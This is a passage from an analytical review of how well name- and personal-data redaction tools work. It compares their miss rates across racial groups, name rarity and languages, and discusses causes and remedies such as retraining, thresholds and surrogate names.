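Popularity had a clearer effect. Most tools, except Stanza and MIST, did worse as names became rarer. Average recall across the nine tools was highest for very popular names. Gender and decade made less difference. No tool did better on men's names than on women's. Stanza, Microsoft and Google did better on popular names from recent decades, while spaCy did better on older ones.

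Xiao and colleagues stress that, on average, the tools found the rarest White names more often than moderately popular Asian names. If rarity alone explained the misses, the reverse should have been true. This fits the 2022 mortgage data, where a large gap remained after the researchers matched the names by rarity.

However, some of these "rare" White names are rare for only one sex. The researchers measured popularity separately for each sex and defined the rarest names as those given to exactly five babies of that sex in the 2000s. Their examples are Glenn, Lyle and Heath for girls, and Nicki, Leslee and Marti for boys. Few girls are called Glenn, but a detector's English training text probably includes many men with that name. The last names in these sets, such as Lofft and Tamaro, do look unusual, but the comparison probably still overstates how well the tools handle rare White names.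 The matched mortgage data are better evidence that a name's origin matters apart from its rarity.

Philter's race gap of zero is a poor reason to choose it, because its recall and precision are low. On the 20 hardest templates, its recall fell to 56.2% and its race gap stayed at zero. Stanza's race gap shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7 on those templates, but its recall dropped by nine points, so its protection became more equal as it got worse. The race gap widened for six of the other tools, even flair, whose gap rose from 0.6 points to 1.4.

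### Newer models and newer tests

Vendors have changed their models since 2022 and 2023, so the figures from those years cannot show how Amazon's or Google's tools perform today.

In an appendix to the hospital study, Xiao and colleagues gave the same 16,000 notes to GPT-4 with a two-sentence instruction to list the names. It found 98.0% of them with 98.0% precision, better than any of the nine tools on both measures. Its equality difference was 0.1 points for race, which was not significant, and 0.6 for gender. For two groups of equal size, a difference of 0.6 means a gap of 1.2 points. Since GPT-4 missed 2.0% of names overall, it must have missed about 1.4% for one sex and 2.6%, nearly twice the rate, for the other.

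In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, Ji, Shen and colleagues also tested newer models, using student essays from a large online course at a US university. They compared Presidio with Microsoft's commercial Azure AI Language service and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on 5,672 of the essays. They used software to guess each student's gender from the first name and country from the last name, then grouped the countries by continent. The miss rates below, in percent, follow from the recall figures they report.

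| Region (number of names) | Presidio | Azure | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas (858) | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Europe (410) | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Asia (500) | 13.6 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Africa (238) | 23.5 | 7.6 | 2.5 |

Presidio and Azure both missed African names significantly more often than other names. Presidio missed them about two and a half times as often as names from the Americas, and Azure about three times as often. Azure also did significantly worse on Asian names. The fine-tuned model showed no significant difference for any region, and none of the three tools performed significantly differently by gender.

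That is good evidence that a language model can come close to equal protection on this kind of text. But the comparison favours the fine-tuned model, which was trained on essays from the same collection, while the other two were used as supplied. GPT-4o-mini found 96.1% of student names after this training, but only 78.0% when it was just given instructions and a few examples, and the breakdown by region does not include this prompted version. About 39% of what the fine-tuned model flagged as student names was something else.

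The group labels are rough as well. The regional figures cover 2,006 of the 2,610 student names in the test essays, which leaves out nearly a quarter. A Kenyan student with an English surname could easily be grouped under the Americas or Europe. The model's 2.5% miss rate for African names comes from six misses among 238 names, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The bias analysis also lists about 100 more names detected by Presidio than the main results do, so the two must count a match differently. The gaps between regions are more reliable than the exact rates.

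Tests on a larger set of models show that good results on American data do not guarantee good results elsewhere. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) filled English hospital notes with invented personal details, first in the style of the United States and then of places where people speak Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali. The notes stayed in English, as they would in a large English-speaking city with many immigrants. BERT, a small language model they had trained on notes with US details, found 99% of the personal data in the US version and 75% to 83% in the others.

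The groups ranked differently depending on the model. Mandarin-style details were Presidio's best category outside the US set, at 94%, but the worst category for one of the small Qwen models, at 65%. Llama-70B, a much larger model used with prompting alone, scored between 95% and 97% for every group. However, a quarter of what it flagged in the US notes was not personal data.

These figures cover addresses, phone numbers and other details as well as names, so an unfamiliar address format could account for some of the loss. Presidio's figures count only the types of data it is designed to remove. The researchers also compared recall on names alone by gender, and concluded that there was no disparity because the differences were mostly under five points. That standard is loose, since five points is more than any equality difference for gender that Xiao and colleagues measured, and a model that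 missed 1% of men's names and 5% of women's would pass.

The newest language models detect nearly all common American names. Pham and colleagues tested 12 language models and two other detection tools on the 200 most popular US baby names of the past century, and 13 of the 14 found at least 96% of them. The same systems found between 59% and 87% of more than 12,000 real but unusual names, each one letter away from the name of a place, company, disease, mineral or bacterium. GPT-5's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%.

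The researchers chose the unusual names to be difficult and did not sort them by ethnicity, so the drop does not measure a racial gap. But it does show that a test on popular names can miss a tool's weaknesses on less common ones. If Xiao and colleagues would link nearly all of the most popular US names to White people, a developer who tests a tool on Emily and Jacob learns very little about how it handles Neha or Rajeev.

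Other recent results are mixed. In real police cases, Walia and colleagues found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter left at least one name visible in 66.6% of cases, Presidio in 71.3%, and a tool running on GPT-5.4 in 22.8%. These figures cover all names together, so they don't show whether the tools missed some groups' names more often. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment on job applications in which a privacy filter removed every Japanese candidate's name. This is limited evidence about redaction, because the experiment studied gender bias in hiring scores and used the filter only to hide names. But it does show that names from outside the English-speaking world are not always missed.

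### What repeats and what does not

The weakness on Asian names is the most persistent pattern. It appears for all three tools in the mortgage and Congress data, for all three commercial services as well as Stanza and NeuroNER in the hospital notes, and for Azure in the student essays. Exceptions include Amazon and Presidio on New York children's names and MIST on hospital notes.

Several tools also did poorly on Black and African names. Every tool did worst on Black names in the New York set, the commercial services did worse on them than on White names in the hospital notes, and two Microsoft tools did worst on African names in the student essays. "Black" and "African" describe different groups here. The hospital study's examples for Black Americans include Ebony, Marlon and Booker, which a detector may miss for different reasons than it would miss a Nigerian surname. The American results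 therefore can't confirm the African ones, even though both show a weakness. In the mortgage data, the direction of the gap depended on the tool, and the matched sample had only 20 Black names.

Most tools miss rare names more often than common ones. In the 2022 study, the full names from Congress also had much lower miss rates than given names alone. The results for gender and for Hispanic names depend on the tool and the dataset. For example, Google's tool missed more girls' names than boys' in 2022, but in the hospital notes a year later it did no worse on women's names than on men's.

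Part of this variation comes from the test documents. Three of the studies used the same type of spaCy name detector, either directly or inside Presidio. It missed about 25% of given names in customer-service lines, 37% of names in hospital notes and 17% of students' names in essays. It did about seven points worse on Black names in the New York set, and about 14 points worse on African names than on names from the Americas in the essays. In the hospital notes, where it missed the largest share of names, its average difference by race was only 1.3 points. A gap measured on one kind of document is therefore a poor guide to the gap on another, even when the software is nearly the same.

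For the same reason, the newer tests can't show whether Google's 2022 gap has closed. They use different tools, names and text. Mansfield and colleagues published their code and all 32 templates, so repeating their test on the current Amazon and Google services would take little work. Until someone does, customers choosing between those services have only results for versions several years old.

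## How much protection is lost outside English?

The studies of English-language tools changed names, and sometimes other details, in English text. Changing the language of the text can make every kind of personal data harder to find, which affects everyone mentioned in it, whatever their name. Some tools do almost as well in French or Spanish as in English, but one of them missed between 2 and 6.5 times as much personal data on a Turkish test as in English. Almost all of the test text is synthetic and some of the main tests have no English baseline, so small differences between languages mean little.

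### From English to Spanish and Italian

Garza and colleagues ran the most direct test of how changing the language affects protection. They trained or prompted several models with synthetic English messages, then tested them on Spanish and Italian ones without further training. Professional translators produced some of these messages and the rest came from English templates, so they differ from the English ones in little besides language. The table gives the percentage of personal data that each model missed. The last column covers a new English dataset of legal, medical, web and social media text.

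| Model | English | Spanish | Italian | New English dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-NER, a conventional name detector | 1.8 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 12.2 | 3.4 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-Q1 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4, shown similar examples | 10.0 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 22.4 |

BERT-NER missed more than six times as much personal data in Spanish as in English. Its precision also fell from 0.907 in English to 0.408 in Spanish and 0.301 in Italian, so most of what it removed in those languages was not personal data. Removing so many words will catch some names by chance, so the amount it missed understates how poorly it recognized personal data. The language models kept their precision above 0.85 in both languages, and GPT-4 missed less in Spanish and Italian than in English.

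Every model's performance fell far more on the new English dataset than on the Spanish or Italian one. Moving a tool from English emails to English legal documents may therefore reduce protection more than moving it to Spanish emails. But Spanish and Italian share an alphabet and many conventions with English, and their test sets were small, so these results don't show how well the tools would work in Arabic or Thai.

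### One filter in nineteen languages

OpenAI published results for its Privacy Filter in 19 languages when it released the model in April 2026. The results combine all of the filter's categories, so they do not show how well it finds names alone.

The test data for six of the languages come from PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark with 7,400 to 8,500 test examples per language. Recall ranged from 0.937 for Dutch to 0.969 for French, with English at 0.965, so the filter missed about twice as large a share of Dutch items (6.3%) as French ones (3.1%). All six scores are below OpenAI's headline recall of 0.980 on the same benchmark, probably because the headline figure counts word fragments, while the language scores seem to count whole items. Their average F1 matches the whole-item figure.

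OpenAI then used its GPT models to write about 950 examples in each of 13 other languages, which had little or no coverage in its synthetic training data. It built a third test from simple sentences with a clue right before the personal item, such as "This is my home landline number" followed by the number. The table shows the miss rates on these two tests, in percent.

| Language | General synthetic text | Clue before the item |
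|---|---|---|
| English | not tested | 4.4 |
| Portuguese | 6.9 | 24.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 7.9 | 21.4 |
| Indonesian | 10.3 | 28.2 |
| Russian | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Hindi | 11.1 | 21.0 |
| Korean | 11.3 | 17.9 |
| Turkish | 11.7 | 28.5 |
| Urdu | 12.3 | 24.1 |
| Bengali | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| Japanese | 13.4 | 24.2 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 14.4 | 28.1 |
| Western Punjabi | 14.7 | not tested |
| Hausa | 19.9 | not tested |

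On the general text, recall fell from 0.931 for Portuguese to 0.801 for Hausa, so the filter missed Hausa items almost three times as often as Portuguese ones. Hausa, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, also had the lowest precision, 0.720, which means that more than a quarter of what the filter removed from Hausa text should have stayed.

The gap is widest on the clue-first test, where recall was 0.956 in English and 0.715 in Turkish. The miss rate was therefore 4.4% in English and 28.5% in Turkish, about 6.5 times as high. However, OpenAI's document also gives an English recall of 0.863 for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 sentences, without explaining the difference. With that figure, the English miss rate is 13.7% and the Turkish rate is only about twice as high. OpenAI's August 2026 version of the document repeats both English figures. Even the lower English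 recall is higher than that of every other language, but the 6.5 ratio needs this caveat.

The Korean result is also odd, because Korean is the only language in the clue-first test with higher recall (0.821) than precision (0.651). OpenAI lists recall first in one of its language tables and precision first in the other, so someone may have swapped the Korean figures. If so, the filter missed 34.9% of the Korean items, more than in any other language.

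The rankings also change between the two tests. Portuguese has the lowest miss rate on general text but a middling one in the clue-first test, more than three times as high. A poor score for a language does not necessarily mean that the filter misses its speakers' names. In the English clue-first sentences, the filter caught 99.4% of names but only 41.4% of addresses. If the pattern is similar in Turkish, much of the Turkish loss could come from addresses.

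### The same filter on other people's tests

OpenAI created most of the language tests for its Privacy Filter itself, using models related to the filter. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the filter on 32 existing benchmarks in 14 languages.

On synthetic customer-support messages, the filter missed 19.5% of the items it should have removed in Spanish and 15.9% in English. Its F1 score, which combines misses and wrong removals, was still higher in Spanish (0.645) than in English (0.596) because it made fewer wrong removals in Spanish. The F1 score was 0.620 in French, 0.601 in German and lowest in Danish, at 0.534.

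Uppala also measured how well the filter found people's names in encyclopedic text, where its scores were much lower. F1 was 0.397 in English, 0.268 in Hindi, 0.198 in Bengali, 0.138 in Chinese, 0.038 in Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.027 in Ukrainian. Because F1 combines precision and recall, these scores cannot be converted into miss rates.

The low scores may be partly by design, because OpenAI trained the filter to find the names of private people and encyclopedic text mostly mentions public figures. Even in English, the filter found only 28.1% of the names. Uppala attributes the low scores to the unfamiliar type of text and argues that the name categories match, but a filter meant to ignore public figures should score badly on a test that counts their names.

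That objection applies to every language, so it does not explain why Farsi and Ukrainian scored so much lower than English. The alphabet does not fully explain the gap either, since Italian and Portuguese use the Latin alphabet and scored 0.05 and 0.07, nearly as low as Farsi. Yet in OpenAI's own tests, the filter found 95.9% of Italian and 93.1% of Portuguese personal data. Scores depend so heavily on the test text that a single figure for either language means little.

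Scores don't always fall outside English. Uppala ran the same kind of text through XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model that its developers had trained to label names in ten languages. It scored 0.546 in English, 0.627 in French and 0.673 in Swedish. Uppala scored it more leniently than Privacy Filter, counting partial matches, so its lead is probably smaller than it looks. But the lenient scoring applied to all of its languages, and English still scored below French and Swedish.

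### What changes from one language to the next

Capital letters help an English detector tell the name "Will" from the verb "will". Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese have no capitals, and German capitalizes every noun, so this clue is missing or weak in those languages. Arabic also joins short words such as "and" to the word that follows, so "and Karim" is written as one word and will not match "Karim" on a list of names.

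Language models split words into fragments before processing them, and they usually split words in unfamiliar scripts into more pieces. Uppala tested whether this explains Privacy Filter's failures. The filter splits an average English word into 1.40 pieces, a Farsi word into 1.65, a Ukrainian word into 2.16 and a Bengali word into 2.42. If splitting were the main cause, Bengali would have the worst score, but Farsi and Ukrainian scored much worse than Bengali. Uppala instead suspects gaps in the training data, but outsiders cannot check this directly.

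**Word boundaries and endings.** Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a detector has to work out where a name starts and stops. The lack of spaces can also cause a tool to miss phone numbers. Many patterns require a word boundary before the first digit, and some programming languages, including Python, do not recognize one between a Chinese character and a digit. In some other languages, a name's ending changes with its grammatical role. Jan Nowak becomes "Jana Nowaka" in the Polish for "I don't know Jan Nowak", so a tool that searches for the exact name will miss it.

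The parts of a name vary by language. Russians have a patronymic, a middle name formed from the father's first name. Colleagues may call Ivan Petrovich Sidorov "Ivan Petrovich", with no surname for a detector to recognize. Many Spanish speakers have two surnames. If a tool expects one, it may turn "María López Echeverri" into "PERSON 1 Echeverri", hiding the common surname and leaving the rarer, more revealing one visible. In Hungarian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the family name comes first.

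It is also hard to test how well tools detect these names. Vats and colleagues instructed the language model that wrote the REDACT benchmark to mark the given name and the family name inside each full name, following local rules. Of six quality checks, the benchmark failed only the one on this step. The model did well on names with one given name and one surname, but worse on patronymics, compound surnames and unusual word orders. The benchmark's labels are therefore least reliable for the names that detectors are most likely to get wrong. All five detectors they tested were weak on the parts of names.

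Identity numbers and dates are written differently in different countries. An Indian Aadhaar number has 12 digits, a Belgian national number 11 and a US Social Security number nine. Many identity numbers include a checksum, one or more digits that software can calculate from the others. A tool that verifies the checksum can ignore a product code that only looks like an identity number. The birth year 1990 is 2533 in the Thai calendar and Heisei 2, the second year of an emperor's reign, in the Japanese calendar. A search pattern that matches only years beginning with 19 or 20 misses both. REDACT includes seven calendars besides the Western one.

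People who speak several languages often combine them in one message, but many tools need the language specified in advance. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes the country and language as input and runs that country's patterns. If an Indian customer in Singapore writes in Chinese and includes an Aadhaar number, the Singapore patterns may not cover it. The REDACT records include texts with no mixing, light mixing and heavy mixing, but Vats and colleagues have not yet measured how much mixing hurts detection.

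### Five detectors in 25 languages

Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 REDACT records, 40 in each of 25 languages, including Arabic, Czech, Thai and Turkish. They tested Presidio, Privacy Filter, two large language models (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and GLiNER, an open model that looks for whatever categories the user names.

The table gives two F1 scores for each detector, one that accepts any overlap with the correct item and one that requires an exact match. The last column gives recall on the most sensitive items, which include religion, health, ethnicity, sexual orientation, criminal history and date of birth.

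| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match | Recall, most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |

In all 25 languages, the two large language models scored highest and Presidio scored lowest. A model that is the best choice for both English and Thai can still give much weaker protection in Thai.

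Privacy Filter's F1 score is much lower under exact matching than when any overlap counts as a success. With the overlap measure, a tool that hid "María" and left both surnames visible would get credit for the full name. Some of the gap probably comes from harmless labelling differences, such as marking a whole address where the benchmark marks the street and city separately. But a user who relies on the higher score may be counting partly hidden names as protected.

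Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items and 23% of the least sensitive ones, such as cities and job titles. It found only 2% of shortened forms like "J. Smith", while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude 84%. The other four detectors did best on the sensitive items. Vats and colleagues warn that the synthetic text may partly explain this, since a generated record might put "Religion: Hindu" on its own line where a real email would mention a temple in passing. Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 is also hard to interpret, because its eight categories do not include religion or health and much of its success came from account and identity numbers.

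The small sample limits what REDACT can show about any one language. Forty records contain roughly 960 personal items, but a detector's errors within one record may not be independent, so the margin of error on a recall near 50% could be anywhere from about 3 points to nearly 15. The ranking of the tools is much more reliable than any ranking of the languages. Because a language model wrote the records, the language models tested may also have performed better on them than they would on real messages.

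### Thirteen countries and no English

Rajgarhia and colleagues' system, RECAP, uses country-specific patterns to find numbers and GPT-4o to find names, addresses, usernames and passwords. GPT-4o then chooses a category when an item fits several, and checks whether short numbers are ages or card security codes. The researchers had experts write about 1,500 texts for 13 combinations of language and country and insert invented personal data.

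RECAP found 60.5% of the items overall, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o working alone and 36.2% for conventional name detectors. The researchers caution that this is "not a one-to-one comparison". The name detectors label only general categories, such as people and places, so the researchers scored them on far fewer items. In Swedish, the name detector's recall of 0.810 beats RECAP's 0.692, but its score covers 253 items and RECAP's covers 1,615. In Vietnamese, the counts are 242 and 2,250. The 82% improvement in F1 that the researchers report over name detectors therefore compares an easier task with a much harder one. The comparison with GPT-4o alone is fairer, since both systems looked for the same list of more than 300 types.

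RECAP's miss rate ranged from 21.4% for Dutch in Belgium to 54.7% for Vietnamese. Dutch in the Netherlands had the second-highest miss rate, 48.3%. The Belgian set had only 45 texts, and the two Dutch sets may have contained different mixes of items. GPT-4o alone found more of the personal data in Hindi (53.4%) than in Dutch from the Netherlands (35.8%) or Portuguese from Portugal (24.7%). If a shortage of training text in a language were the main problem, GPT-4o should have done better in Dutch and Portuguese than in Hindi. Local formats and the choice of test items seem to matter at least as much.

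These miss rates are not comparable with OpenAI's much lower ones. Rajgarhia and colleagues count an item as found only if the system marks exactly the right characters, and many of their 300 types are more obscure than OpenAI's eight. The study also has no English set, so it cannot measure how much protection people lose by writing in another language.

### Arabic, South Asian and African languages

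Redaction tools perform poorly on Arabic in several tests. Arabic has the third-highest miss rate among the 13 languages in OpenAI's general test, the 11 foreign languages in its clue-first test, and the 13 sets in the RECAP study, whose Arabic texts came from the United Arab Emirates. Farsi's near-zero score in Uppala's test fits this pattern, although Farsi is a different language that shares the script. Because the studies use different tools and texts, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single score.

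Hindi usually ranks near the middle of the languages tested. Privacy Filter missed 11.1% of the Hindi items in OpenAI's general test, slightly less than in Urdu (12.3%) and Bengali (12.5%). It missed 14.7% in Western Punjabi, which is spoken mainly in Pakistan. Hindi is the only South Asian language in REDACT and in the RECAP study, so the evidence for the others comes mostly from OpenAI's and Uppala's tests of a single filter.

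The record is even thinner for sub-Saharan Africa. Hausa is the only language from the region in any of these tests, and it had the worst result in the one test that included it. Rajgarhia and colleagues cite a 2024 study of personal data detection in Luganda, a language of Uganda. A study in the *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026 @ LREC 2026* compares ways of choosing which other languages to train on when a language has little labelled text. It covers Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili, Igbo and Kinyarwanda and includes name recognition among its three tasks, but it does not test redaction.

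One reason for these gaps is that testing requires text containing real personal data, which nobody can freely share. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) give this as their reason for training a multilingual detector on 4,910 synthetic texts. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) also used synthetic text for their multilingual collection of conversation transcripts. German is a rare exception. *Redakto* (2026) describes detectors trained and tested on 175,000 messages from a collection of about 1.5 million naturally written German emails.

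Synthetic text can at least make the comparison between languages fairer. *MultiGraSCCo* (2026) presents a benchmark in ten languages, created by machine translation. The translations keep the labels and replace the names of people and cities with ones that suit each language. Medical professionals confirmed the quality of the translations. Because every language has the same documents, a difference in miss rates could not come from one language having harder documents or a different mix of personal data. OpenAI's general test and the RECAP study do not rule out that possibility.

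## Why are some names missed more often, and can the gap be closed?

Most tests of English-language tools found that they miss Asian and Black names more often than White ones. This may be because many of these names are also ordinary words and others are short or rare, or because the tools were trained on too few of them. The training explanation has the best evidence, because Xiao and colleagues tested it by retraining two tools on different names.

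### Names that are also words

Mansfield and colleagues used WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to find given names that can also mean something other than a person. The tools missed 42% of names with another meaning and 24% of the rest. The hardest names to detect in the audit included Said, Major, Royal, Houston, Malaysia and Egypt.

The 18-point penalty for names that are also words probably doesn't explain the whole racial gap. On the mortgage names matched for rarity, the three tools missed an average of 39.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 23.2% of White ones, a gap of about 16 points. Double meanings alone would produce that gap only if the share of names that are also words were about 90 percentage points higher in the Asian and Pacific Islander set, but that set includes Nguyen, Rajesh and Jayesh, which have no other meaning in English.

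The penalty also differed between groups and was especially large for Black-associated names. Joy, an Asian-associated name in this data, was missed 60% less often than Blessing, a Black-associated one. Georgia (White) was missed 25% less often than Egypt (Black). One plausible reason is that English speakers have long used Joy and Georgia as first names, so a detector's training text probably includes both as names. Two pairs chosen as illustrations can't establish this, and Amazon and Google do not publish their training data.

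Xiao and colleagues found the same weakness in hospital notes. An Dizon and An Son had the lowest recall of all the names they sampled, and Cleveland Spikes had the fifth lowest. They then compared only first names that have another meaning, such as Faith, June and Cliff for White people, Prince, Ivory and Kenya for Black people, and Long, Young and Can for Asian people. The ranking of the three groups stayed much the same for every tool except Stanza, which suggests that double meanings are not the main cause of the racial gap.

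That is good evidence that double meanings are not the main cause, though the lists are short and not evenly matched. June and Faith are familiar first names, while "can" and "long" are among the most common words in English. Every name tested had a second meaning, but the test did not control for how much more common that meaning was than the name.

Many of these misses were partial. When the researchers counted catching the surname alone as a success, recall rose considerably for most of the tools, particularly Google, NeuroNER and Philter. Removing "Spikes" and leaving "Cleveland" gives some protection, but a reader who knows the patient may still identify them from the first name.

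### Short names and rare names

The tools in Mansfield and colleagues' study did best on names of six or seven letters and got worse as names got shorter. Many Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese names are very short in the Latin alphabet, like the two-letter names in the mortgage data. But length does not explain the whole gap either, because at almost every length the tools missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than Hispanic and White ones. Being short also seemed to raise the miss rate more for Asian and Black names.

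Rarity also raises miss rates, but Google's 32.6-point gap appeared among names with similar census counts. Matching names by census count may not fully control for rarity, because detectors learn from text, and two names with equal counts can differ greatly in how often they appear in English news or web pages.

### Names that resemble something else

Pham and colleagues' benchmark, AMBENCH, consists of unusual names that are each one letter away from the name of something else. The researchers collected the names mainly from genealogy sites and other public name lists, and put each into five two-sentence passages that could describe either a person or a thing. One passage begins "I am currently searching for", followed by the name.

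The paper's summary reports that recall drops by 20 to 40% compared with more recognizable names, meaning percentage points relative to the popular baby names. The drop was between 18 and 41 points for ten of the 12 language models. It was only 9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which also had trouble with the popular names, and 49 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These figures give each type of look-alike equal weight, so the 677 names that resemble bacteria count as much as the 5,245 that resemble diseases. GPT-5 found 62% of the difficult names by this measure and 72% when every name counts equally. It found 87% of the names that resemble places but only 12% of those that resemble minerals.

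AMBENCH reports no results by ethnicity, and its difficult names are both rarer than the popular ones and closer to other words, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effects of rarity and resemblance. The researchers also compared recall with the number of Google search results for each name. Among names resembling companies or bacteria, more common ones were easier to find, but for the other types this held only for some models. For mineral-like names, recall fell again among the most common ones.

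Overlooking a name is a worse error than mislabelling it as an organization, because a tool that removes organizations as well as people would still hide the mislabelled name. GPT-4o labelled 33% of the company-like names as organizations and overlooked almost none of them, but it overlooked 84% of the mineral-like names, which no later step would remove.

People also miss difficult names more often. In a survey of 204 English-speaking adults, respondents identified 97% of the popular names as people but only 66% of the difficult ones. The researchers had picked difficult names that models often get wrong, so the survey does not show whether people do better than models overall.

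### The words around the name

Thin context cannot by itself create a racial gap in a name-substitution test, because every group's names appear in the same sentences, but it can widen one. When a name sits in the middle of a medication list, the detector has to rely more on the name itself, so the name's familiarity matters more. This fits the hospital results, in which the race gap widened for six of the nine tools on the hardest notes.

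Most tools in the hospital study also did worse on names that didn't match the gender implied by the text. But each racial group had equal numbers of men's and women's names in the same notes, so these mismatches probably contribute little to the race gap. Xiao and colleagues also found that their results held when they used only men's names in notes about men and only women's names in notes about women.

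### Changing the names a detector learns from

Xiao and colleagues then tested the training explanation. They retrained spaCy's detector and NeuroNER on two kinds of text, hospital notes and Wikipedia articles. Each kind was filled with either 160 diverse names (ten from each of their 16 name sets) or 160 of the most popular US names. They trained each version on 1,000 texts, tested it on 1,600 hospital notes containing names it had not seen in training, and repeated the procedure five times.

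The table gives recall in percent and the race gap as an equality difference (average distance from overall recall) in percentage points.

| Training text and names | spaCy recall | spaCy race gap | NeuroNER recall | NeuroNER race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 62.3 | 2.7 | 95.3 | 4.4 |
| Hospital notes, diverse names | 95.0 | 2.4 | 97.8 | 1.9 |
| Hospital notes, popular names | 73.7 | 9.4 | 86.5 | 6.5 |
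| Wikipedia, diverse names | 83.0 | 7.1 | 94.3 | 4.1 |
| Wikipedia, popular names | 49.2 | 5.9 | 77.7 | 6.2 |

The two versions of each tool trained on hospital notes differ only in the names in those notes. spaCy's racial gap was about four times as wide when it was trained on popular names as when it was trained on diverse ones, and NeuroNER's was more than three times as wide. The choice of training names can therefore create a racial gap. This makes it much more likely, though not certain, that Google's and Amazon's gaps arose in the same way.

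The NeuroNER result is particularly informative because the tool had been trained on the same collection of hospital notes, with other names in them. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (Bao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that those names were not real either, because the collection's publishers had replaced the patients' details with realistic substitutes. It also cites a 2010 experiment in which a detector trained on original medical records found 97.8% of the personal details in similar records, but only 81.6% after the researchers replaced those details with invented ones. Detectors evidently learn a good deal about the particular names and formats they are trained on.

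Retraining on hospital notes with diverse names worked well for both spaCy and NeuroNER. Precision rose along with recall, so the extra protection did not come from removing more ordinary words. Diverse names were not enough by themselves, because retraining on Wikipedia text with such names barely changed NeuroNER's performance and widened spaCy's race gap.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the best version reduced bias for both tools, especially by race and popularity. NeuroNER's race gap fell by more than half, from 4.4 to 1.9 points, but spaCy's fell only from 2.7 to 2.4, a drop smaller than the standard error of 0.5 on the new figure. The average distance by gender for spaCy rose from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

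spaCy's race gap also means something different after retraining. Suppose that two of the four racial groups lie above the average miss rate and two lie below it, all by the same distance. Before retraining, with 37.7% of names missed overall, the groups would have miss rates of about 40% and 35%. Afterwards, with 5.0% missed, they would have rates of about 7.4% and 2.6%. Everyone is much better protected, but the worse-off groups would now be almost three times as likely to have a name missed.

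The test names were new to the tools, but the researchers chose them from the same 16 sets as the training names, using the same rules and US data. The experiment shows that learning some Black-associated American names helps a tool find others, but not that the same training would help with Hmong or Nigerian names.

A change in the type of text can also undo the benefit. The GPT-4o-mini model that Ji and colleagues trained on student essays had no significant gap between regions, but it found only 78.8% of the names in transcripts of online English lessons. After further training on ten of those transcripts, it found 98.9%. This is an easy fix for a school or hospital that can label a few of its own documents.

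### Catching more names, and what it costs

Lowering the decision threshold is simpler than retraining. It helps when a detector gives unfamiliar names low scores, but not when the detector doesn't score them at all. It also doesn't work on a language model that returns a list of names without scores.

A developer could also set a separate threshold for each language so that recall is the same in all of them. This is practical because software can usually identify the language of a text before it looks for names. It would equalize exposure, but not the damage to the text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter already removes too much from Hausa text, and a lower threshold would remove still more, giving Hausa speakers better privacy but less usable records. Separate thresholds for ethnic groups within English are harder, because the tool would have to guess the origin of a name it has not yet found.

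Prompts can help language models miss fewer names. Pham and colleagues told three models to consider that an unusual phrase might be a name, which raised average recall on AMBENCH by one to four points. When they also included a worked example of the exact kind of mistake, recall rose from 82% to 93% for GPT-5-mini, from 71% to 94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 84% for the small open model gpt-oss-20B. Wrong removals stayed below 1%, although the passages were so short that they contained little to remove by mistake. The researchers call the example a cheat because a developer would have to know the weakness in advance. They suggest that a list of rare names and known failures could serve the same purpose.

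Many existing tools already over-redact heavily. On the student essays, Presidio correctly found 2,172 names but wrongly flagged 6,849 other items as names. Microsoft's Azure service found 2,451 and wrongly flagged 7,074, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini found 2,507 and wrongly flagged 1,597. The fine-tuned model cost $0.92 per million tokens (fragments of text), including training, compared with $4.90 for Azure.

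Ji and colleagues tried to remove the remaining false alarms by having a second model check each flagged item. This cut false alarms from 1,597 to 278, but it also restored 409 students' real names. A version that wrote out its reasoning first restored 246 names and left 704 false alarms. This kind of checker cannot catch names that the detector missed. It could also widen a gap between groups if it is more likely to reject flags on unfamiliar names, but the study did not test this.

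Reviewers who see only the flagged items cannot recover names the software missed. Reading the full text can recover them, but it is slow, and Pham and colleagues' survey suggests that reviewers will have trouble with some of the same names as the software. Respondents also mistook 40% of the names of well-known places, companies and other non-human entities for names of people, so human readers over-redact as well.

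### Hiding missed names among fake ones

Since no detector catches every name, some hospitals replace each detected name with a realistic fake one instead of a black bar or a label. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". If the text reads "PERSON saw Dr. PERSON, and Priya agreed to the operation", Priya is obviously a real name the tool missed. If it reads "Emma saw Dr. Collins, and Priya agreed to the operation", a reader cannot be sure which names are real.

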